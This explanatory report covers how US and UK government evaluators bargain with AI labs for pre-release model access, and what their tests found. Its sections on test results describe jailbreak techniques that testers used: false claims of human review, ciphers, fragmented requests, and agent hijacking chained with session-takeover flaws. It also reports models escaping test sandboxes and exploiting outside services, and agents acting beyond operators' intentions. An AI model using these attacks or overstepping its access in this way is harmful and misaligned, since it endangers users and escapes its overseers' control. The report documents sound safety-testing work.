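# What government evaluators offer AI labs in return for early access to models

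## Why do government testers have to bargain for early access?

Government evaluators in the United States and Britain have to offer AI labs something in return for early access, meaning the use of a model before its release, because they mostly work under agreements that a lab can decline. The labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable models. In a pre-release test, evaluators from outside the lab, some of them from government, look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards that should keep users from reaching those abilities.

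Britain's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent agency, NIST. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), called CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The same story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*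 (2026), describes it as tiny and without a permanent leader.

Private organisations test models too. METR measures how much work a model can do on its own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in hacking. Governments began testing models partly because some tests require secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can evaluate risks to national security, since the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The same paper said that the new institute, UK AISI, would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. A drug regulator can offer a company permission to sell in exchange for scrutiny, but UK AISI had nothing similar to offer when it began.

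### What access can mean

Evaluators may give the model questions and tasks, along with tools such as the ability to run code, and score how far it gets. They may try to jailbreak the model by writing prompts that trick it into ignoring its safety training. Or they may measure how much the model helps a person with a harmful task. How much these tests reveal depends on what the lab provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a lab can limit: how deeply testers can access the model, what the lab tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

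With *black-box* access, a tester sends prompts and reads the model's responses. Ordinary users of a public product have this kind of access, with refusals and filters switched on and a limit on the number of queries. That is a poor basis for a test because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Evaluators therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all refusals and filters removed. Labs frequently supply CAISI with one, according to NIST. Evaluators also ask to see the model's reasoning, the text it writes on the way to an answer, which helps them distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from real inability.

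*Grey-box* access adds a partial view of how the model works. Testers might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or train it further on their own data to draw out abilities that prompting misses. *White-box* access lets testers see all of the model's internal calculations. It may include the weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. But testers can do much white-box work through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers, so a lab need not hand over a copy to give deep access.

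The internal documents that labs share vary just as widely. At the low end, OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. At the high end, labs would share full internal test reports and transcripts, which would let an outsider check such a statement. Testing time varies too. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. They rely instead on tools they already have, so generous access of other kinds loses much of its value.

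Government evaluators get more access than most outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few collaborations with government institutes had also included access to models' reasoning and internal documentation.

### Why the lab holds the stronger hand

If the two sides fail to agree, the evaluator loses nearly everything it wanted, while the lab may lose very little. The lab still releases its model on the day it chose, relying on its own tests. The evaluator has to wait until then to examine the public product, with its filters and usage caps in place, and by that time any harm may have begun.

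This imbalance exists because the lab owns the model. The model is on the lab's computers, and outsiders can see only its inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that to look deeper after an accident, a regulator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model. Testers need the same cooperation before release, and because only the lab knows when a model will be ready, it can offer them four weeks or four days.

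Neither institute had a general legal power to demand models when these arrangements began, so both had to bargain for access. In 2024 a House of Commons committee voiced concern, as Computer Weekly reported, that UK AISI had been unable to get access to some models for testing before release, despite the labs' voluntary commitments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Public embarrassment was about the only sanction available, and the committee, according to Tech Monitor, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. The government's reply, which SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises, promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

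More than two years after the committee's warning, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's defences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the institute relies on the labs' goodwill and that its access has been under threat. The American testing framework of August 2026 is also voluntary, at least on paper, and the White House has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

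Labs have nonetheless given government testers considerable early access voluntarily. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI already received recent frontier models before their release, and CAISI's tally of evaluations also suggests that labs are cooperating. Labs must be getting something that outweighs the costs of giving access, or else those costs are smaller than they look.

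### What a lab risks by agreeing

Leaks are the most obvious danger. A tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to words can use them to work out details of its design. Staff who examine several labs' models may unintentionally pass know-how from one lab to another. If leaked, a model with reduced safeguards or a list of the tricks that defeat a lab's filters would be useful to criminals.

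The most complete account of these dangers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much different kinds of access contribute to different security risks. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to bring about without it. "Medium" means that the access helps appreciably, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the paper gives no rating.

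| What the tester can do or see | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts, read outputs | medium | – | high | low | medium |
| Read the model's internals | high | – | medium | high | – |
| Change the model's internals | medium | high | high | medium | high |
| See training data | – | medium | low | high | – |
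| See evaluation data and results | – | low | medium | high | – |
| Use the computing infrastructure | medium | medium | low | medium | high |

Deeper access to a model carries more risk, though the risk grows unevenly. A tester who can only send prompts may still find jailbreaks, and may copy some of the model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Permission to read the internals makes it possible to steal the weights. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous, because a tester, or an intruder using a tester's password, could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. A lab also has to worry about how the evaluator stores its results, because a report on where a model's defences fail is itself sensitive.

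The ratings are informed opinion, based on published research, reported incidents, and three workshops and individual consultations that involved 39 experts in all, some of them from labs. The paper calls the ratings indicative. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The closest thing to a real case is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the complete model appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had distributed copies of the model, which a lab that keeps the weights on its own servers does not do.

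Hurel and colleagues also leave government testers out of their scope, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats access by governments as a separate case. The technical routes to harm should be much the same whoever does the testing, but the setting differs. A government can vet its staff and work in classified facilities, which should lower the risk. But it may also bring in evaluators from several agencies, and each additional person who reads a sensitive finding raises the risk.

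The demand on the lab's time and staff is a more certain drawback. Someone at the lab must set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and people with the right experience tend to be busy just before a launch. A long test can delay the release. The results may also not apply to the released model, because the lab may keep changing it during the 20 business days.

Tests can also go wrong. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) includes UK AISI, a government tester, among the organisations that reported AI agents acting beyond their operators' intentions.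 Labs' own tests carry the same risk. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation disclosed in July.

Testing may also produce a worrying result, which could force late repairs and would damage the lab's reputation if it became public. If someone is later harmed, a claimant's lawyer could use the dated, pre-release report to argue that the lab knew of the danger and released the model anyway. A lab that never sought a test has no such report, although a court might hold that failure against it.

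### When a lab will agree

These considerations fit into one line. A lab that is free to refuse will take part only if

> value of findings + reputation + legal protection + penalties avoided ≥ delay + leak risk + damage from bad findings

This requirement, the participation condition, is what economists call a participation constraint. The *value of findings* is what the lab learns that its own staff would not have discovered. *Reputation* is the extra confidence that customers, investors and officials have in a model because outsiders have examined it. *Legal protection* is any reduction in liability, whether through a safe harbour (a rule that limits liability for those who meet stated conditions) or because the test is evidence of care. *Penalties avoided* are whatever a government would do to a lab that refused, from publicly naming it to harsher measures. This term is zero if the government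 can do nothing.

Early access has three drawbacks for a lab. *Delay* includes lost sales and lost ground to competitors while the release is held up, as well as the staff time the test takes. *Leak risk* is the chance that the model, trade secrets or details of safeguard flaws get out, weighted by the damage that would follow. *Damage from bad findings* includes the publicity, the repairs and a record that might be used in court.

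Finding a flaw mostly helps the lab if the evaluator reports it privately with months to spare, but mostly hurts the lab if it appears in a public report a week before launch. Much of the bargaining over an access agreement, the document that sets the terms, is therefore likely to concern who learns of a result and when.

The condition also applies separately to each increase in access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, since labs often volunteer for outside tests, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. But volunteering is good evidence only about the access labs have granted, and weak evidence about the access they have withheld, where the leak risk is higher and the likely findings are worse. The condition also counts public safety only so far as it affects the lab's reputation, its liability or its treatment by government, so a test could be well worth having for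 society and still fail the condition.

An evaluator that can't compel labs to give it access has to make participation more attractive to them. It can produce better findings or guard secrets more closely, which harms no one. It can also soften its conclusions, accept a more limited view of the model or agree to stay silent, but each of these makes the test less useful to everyone else while making participation easier for the lab. Critics of voluntary testing suspect three harms.

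*Regulatory capture* is a public body's steady tendency to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because an evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to avoid offending the lab. Brundage and colleagues identify this dependence as a conflict of interest in current practice.

*Selective disclosure* means showing testers or the public only the information that suits the discloser. A lab might show evaluators only the filtered version of a model, or publish only its best test runs.

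*Evaluation-shopping* means choosing among evaluators, or among their results, to get the most favourable verdict. A lab can do this whenever it picks its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

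## What do the agreements signed so far promise each side?

Labs promise governments access to their models and information about them. Governments promise feedback on safety and protection for secrets, and Britain adds wider partnerships on public services and infrastructure. Very little of this is enforceable, and outsiders can read only some of the terms. Britain has published its memoranda with three labs, but these contain just a few lines on testing. The American agreements cover testing before release, but the US government has published only announcements of them.

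### The American testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do and usually creates no legal duties. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. Each lab would let the institute use its major new models before and after public release. The institute and each lab would also do joint research on how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute "plans to provide feedback" on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI.

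A plan to give feedback is weaker than a commitment to give it. The announcement also leaves out most of what determines how useful a test can be. It does not define a major new model, set a minimum testing time or mention reduced-safeguard models. The memoranda may settle these points, but their text does not appear to be public, and freedom-of-information requests do not seem to have produced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include all the leading AI companies.

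OpenAI may have had another reason to sign. California's governor was then considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill that carried penalties, and OpenAI had written to the state's lawmakers with its concerns. When the institute announced the memoranda, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* took this as a dig at the bill. A lab can cite a voluntary national arrangement when it argues against binding state rules, but one post is weak evidence that OpenAI signed for this reason.

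In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The earlier partnerships presumably include the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI did not explain in the announcement which terms changed.

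It does give more detail than its predecessor about what the labs provide. CAISI may test models before and after release, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. This is a bigger commitment for a lab than giving one small institute access to a finished product, because more people see the model, often with its safeguards reduced.

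In return, the agreements support information-sharing that leads to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so a lab may learn about flaws but doesn't have to fix them. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, which could spare a lab from dealing with several agencies. The announcement doesn't promise that a good result will ease a model's release or explain what CAISI would do about an alarming one.

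The 2026 announcement no longer mentions the plan to give feedback together with Britain, and it adds the aim of helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Both announcements are press releases, so these differences may reflect the priorities of a new administration more than any change in the contracts.

Neither announcement specifies who decides whether to publish a result. In practice, the administration has strongly influenced that decision. In June 2026, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented a new executive order.

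### Britain's memoranda

Between February and December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each is a page or two long. Testing is a small part of each partnership, which mostly concerns how the government might use the lab's products and how the lab might support the British economy.

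DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) begins with public services, where the two sides would explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. Anthropic would also explore ways to support British startups and universities, help secure the supply chain for advanced AI, and provide data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models across the economy. Only one sentence covers testing. In it, both sides agree to continue research with UK AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI systems and to work together on reducing the risks. Anthropic also presented the deal mainly as a way to improve public services.

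DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) also covers infrastructure. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has set aside for data centres, and may work with departments on justice, defence and education technology. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, and this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. Both sides therefore commit to collaborate in general, but each specific activity is optional.

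Google DeepMind accepted more specific terms in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. It will also share more information about their abilities and effects, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. British scientists will get priority access to its research tools, such as WeatherNext for forecasting and AlphaGenome for genetics. Google will explore offering government departments "Gemini for Government", named after its main AI model, and will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The agreement lasts 36 months.

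The memorandum does not define "priority technical access". It could mean access ahead of other outside testers, deeper access to the model, or access before release. Neither of the other two memoranda mentions access to models before release. Yet UK AISI does receive recent frontier models early, so that access must be based on something other than these texts.

Part of the explanation is that testing began before the agreements were signed. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to existing partnerships with the institute. Any detailed terms, such as those on timing and confidentiality, are probably in separate documents or in working habits built up over several releases.

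Isaac and Larter of Google DeepMind also announced what appears to be a separate memorandum, on research with UK AISI. It covers joint publications and shared access to the company's models, data and ideas. The planned topics include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, the emotional effects of AI on its users, and AI's likely impact on the labour market. Unlike a test report, a partnership like this gives a lab skilled outside researchers working on problems it also wants to solve.

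### The procurement clauses

A lab that helps the government with security might hope that the government will buy its products. All three British memoranda have a clause about procurement, but the wording differs. The ones with Anthropic and OpenAI use the same awkward sentence, "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions." This probably means that the government remains free to buy from whomever it likes, but it does not expressly rule out an advantage for the lab.

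Under Google DeepMind's memorandum, which is much clearer, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in current or future competitions. DSIT adds that it intends to follow procurement law, and that neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in later purchases. The memorandum also creates no financial commitments and no obligation to reach a commercial agreement.

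DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on the February 2025 memorandum, which shows that a memorandum can lead to government work. Better public services were the memorandum's main subject from the start, so the project isn't evidence that DSIT favoured Anthropic, let alone that it rewarded the company for letting UK AISI test its models. But because DSIT houses the evaluator, negotiates the partnership and picks the supplier, a lab could reasonably suspect that a refusal in one area would count against it in another, despite the clause.

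### What Executive Order 14409 offers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a second American route to early access, for models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, decides which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified benchmark. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the labs.

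Under such a framework, a lab could ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the lab could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it before the public so they can strengthen their defences. The lab and the government would choose these partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the public launch may come later. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before that launch. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks before launch, the public would get it on day 44 at the earliest. For a lab in close competition with others, the partners' period could matter as much as the government's.

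Industry had already bargained the government's period down to 30 days. A draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, raised concerns. BGR's Sean Cooksey called the cut a minor win for the tech industry, because most of the draft survived and the fear remained that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. The change cut the maximum delay by two thirds but left the other drawbacks of participating about the same.

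The order offers to protect the lab's secrets in exchange for access. The framework must set appropriate requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and the use and disclosure of what the government receives. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls these protections critical for developers that want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests.

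But the order leaves the protections to be defined in the framework, and its closing provisions create no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If an official leaked details of a model, the lab could not sue under the order and would need to rely on a contract or some other law.

The Congressional Research Service identifies two further drawbacks. Sensitive details of several labs' models would accumulate in federal systems, making those systems a more attractive target for attackers. Labs that take part may face more probing questions about how they design and train their models and what their own attack tests have found.

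A say in choosing trusted partners could benefit a lab financially, because the partners get the model first and may well be its customers. The government might otherwise pass over the lab's most important clients. The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to make it easier for federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could widen the market for the most capable models, although the order does not commit anyone to buying them.

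Officials are also to share their assessments of models with developers "as appropriate", which lets officials decide when to share them. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, but the government has powers outside that section. In June it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

### The unpublished framework

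The administration finished the framework on time and has kept it secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, so three of the labs whose models the government most wants to see had a chance to shape the terms. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies and told them that the White House would not publish it. A lab that doesn't know the terms can't weigh the delay against the protection, and Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not join because they knew too little about the framework.

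Most of what is publicly known about the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their release versions as possible.

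If that account is right, the framework addresses the risk of leaks. Access logs and secure storage are sensible defences against theft and against access that continues after a test ends, although involving several offices makes security harder. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but leaves less time to fix the problems testers find.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may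 release products without any legislation authorizing it to do so.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the documents naming the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the arrangement
- the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would withhold them all. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

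The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The government claims that the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, is exempt from disclosure on several grounds, including national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. But officials had already gone through the framework with several companies in August, so the secrecy mainly affects the public and the labs that were not included.

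Another 28 of the records are messages in which the government tells labs which trusted partners it has cleared to receive a covered model before its release. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. This suggests that, in the joint choice of partners, labs propose their own customers and officials approve them. The messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was clearing partners before it had finished writing the rules.

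The government has also kept a commercial secret for the labs, as the order promised, by refusing to release the customer lists. But the refusal is weak evidence of how well officials would protect a model, because the secrecy suited the government too.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's refusal, and the framework was still unpublished in early November.

### A public sample of NIST's terms

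NIST has published one related contract, a 2023 template for members of its AI safety consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that work with the agency on ways to measure AI. The template covers joint research, not government tests of a lab's unreleased model, and CAISI's testing agreements may contain quite different terms. But four of the template's clauses bear on early access, and they show what NIST has been willing to sign with AI companies.

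One clause protects proprietary information, such as trade secrets, that a member shares. A testing agreement would almost certainly need similar protection for details of a model's design. It would also have to settle the harder question of whether a flaw that government testers discover is the lab's secret or the government's finding.

The parties have 30 days to review results before publication, which is a much weaker right than a veto. In a model test, a review period would let the lab remove trade secrets from a report and fix flaws before criminals could read about them. It would also delay warnings to the public. If a test ended a week before launch and the evaluator sent its draft to the lab that day, the report could not appear until about three weeks after launch.

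NIST also declines to endorse members' products. Under such a clause, a lab could tell customers that the government had tested its model, but not that it had approved it. This limits the reputational benefit of taking part, but also protects the evaluator, which would otherwise share the blame if an approved model later caused harm.

A party can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, so even a binding contract would not tie a lab to its evaluator for long. A lab unhappy with one report could leave well before its next model was ready. The template also has an indemnity clause about who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

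These terms may have changed since 2023. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and broadened its research goals, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). NIST also warned existing members that it might ask them to sign amendments reflecting the group's new direction.

The table lists what each side gives under each agreement. The entries for the American testing agreements come from NIST's announcements, and those for the framework come from the text of the executive order.

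| Agreement | What the lab gives | What the government gives | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | Planned feedback on safety improvements | Voluntary; text unpublished |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Access before and after release, often to reduced-safeguard models | Information that supports voluntary improvements; classified testing; one main point of contact | Unclear; text unpublished |
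| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Research with UK AISI; economic data; help with public services | Collaboration on public services and research | No |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Collaboration on security risks, possibly with a new information-sharing programme | Possible public-sector projects and a possible role in AI Growth Zones | No |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI; science tools for researchers | Joint research; talks on a Gemini offer for departments | No; lasts 36 months |
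| Framework under Executive Order 14409, from August 2026 | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Protection for secrets; a say in choosing partners; assessments "as appropriate" | Voluntary; the order creates no enforceable rights; framework unpublished |
| NIST consortium template, 2023 (joint research only) | Participation in research | Protection for proprietary information; 30-day review before publication; no endorsement | Yes, as a contract, until a party leaves on 30 days' notice |

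## What do labs gain from the test results?

Labs gain private reports of weaknesses in their products, which they can fix, and measurements of how dangerous a model's abilities are. They can also tell customers and officials that a government has examined their models. The best evidence that the reports are useful dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found and the labs had fixed. The accounts are detailed, but the labs wrote them, and neither lab said how much of the testing produced nothing useful.

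### How a test leads to a fix

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), is an example of the whole process. It began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent (a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer) in July and GPT-5 in August.

The first step is scoping, which means deciding what to attack and what counts as success. Here the testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI did not tie the work to one launch, so UK AISI had months instead of the few days that testers often get.

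OpenAI then gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and reduced-safeguard models, which labs call "helpful-only". The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI turned off some defences so that the testers could attack the others separately, and it suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts.

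As UK AISI probed the safeguards, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. The reports led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for harmful content. One group of flaws had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

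UK AISI then attacked the strengthened system, and the cycle repeated. Retesting matters because a fix may block the exact prompt in a report but not a slightly different one. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. In normal use, those warnings would probably have got an attacker banned.

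OpenAI didn't give a before-and-after measurement, such as the hours needed to find a jailbreak, or say how many of the reports led to no change. And because UK AISI could see things that real attackers can't, some of the failures it found would have been much harder for a criminal to discover. Fixing them still helps against a very skilled attacker or one with inside information, but that doesn't mean each of the dozen reports averted a disaster.

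### The other flaws found in 2025

CAISI's biggest published success for a lab was in ordinary computer security. In July 2025 it began working with OpenAI to look for ways to attack ChatGPT Agent, and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

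CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI found these flaws after OpenAI had tested and released the product, which is good evidence that a government test can add something. It is weaker evidence for the value of *early* access, because CAISI attacked the released version, although it had used its early access to learn how the system was built. Outsiders with only the public product might have found the same flaws, though they would have started out knowing less about the design.

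Anthropic's case more clearly involves early access. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to spot and stop jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what they found before and after release. Testers got past early classifiers by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or broke them into innocent-looking pieces.

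One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's usual detection missed, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. A lab would much rather learn of a design problem like this while it is still building the system. The testers also built software that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into a strong one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences when it published the account.

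Anthropic credits deep access for much of this. It gave testers models with protections ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to harder targets. It also shared its safeguard designs and a record of known vulnerabilities, and it let testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked. With the scores, testers can tell whether a refused attempt came closer than the last one, and can improve the attack step by step.

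Both evaluators publicised the labs' accounts. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", and the AI Security Institute said such work was meant to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. These statements do not independently confirm the accounts, since all four organisations benefit if their cooperation looks successful. The details in the accounts are more persuasive than the praise, because OpenAI had little reason to invent an attack that could have taken over its customers' sessions, and a purely promotional account would probably have left out CAISI's first, mistaken judgement.

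### What UK AISI measured in 2026

The main results that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2026 are about what models can do. One example is its test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills that Anthropic announced on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

The simpler kind of test, called capture-the-flag, requires a model to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each task tests only one skill, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines.

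UK AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

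The ranges had no human defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), so a higher limit would probably have produced better scores.

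The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain part of these differences. Still, the newer version's success on both ranges is a useful warning to a lab that a model can become more dangerous between official releases, after the main round of testing.

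OpenAI patched its agent in a day, but a lab can't remove a model's hacking ability that quickly. It can use the measurement of that ability to decide who should have the model and how strong the safeguards must be. A government minister told the House of Lords in June that very few organisations besides UK AISI had received Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said the access was used to identify risks in advance. But UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview mentions no change Anthropic made in response, so the report is much weaker evidence of a benefit to the lab than the repairs of 2025 are.

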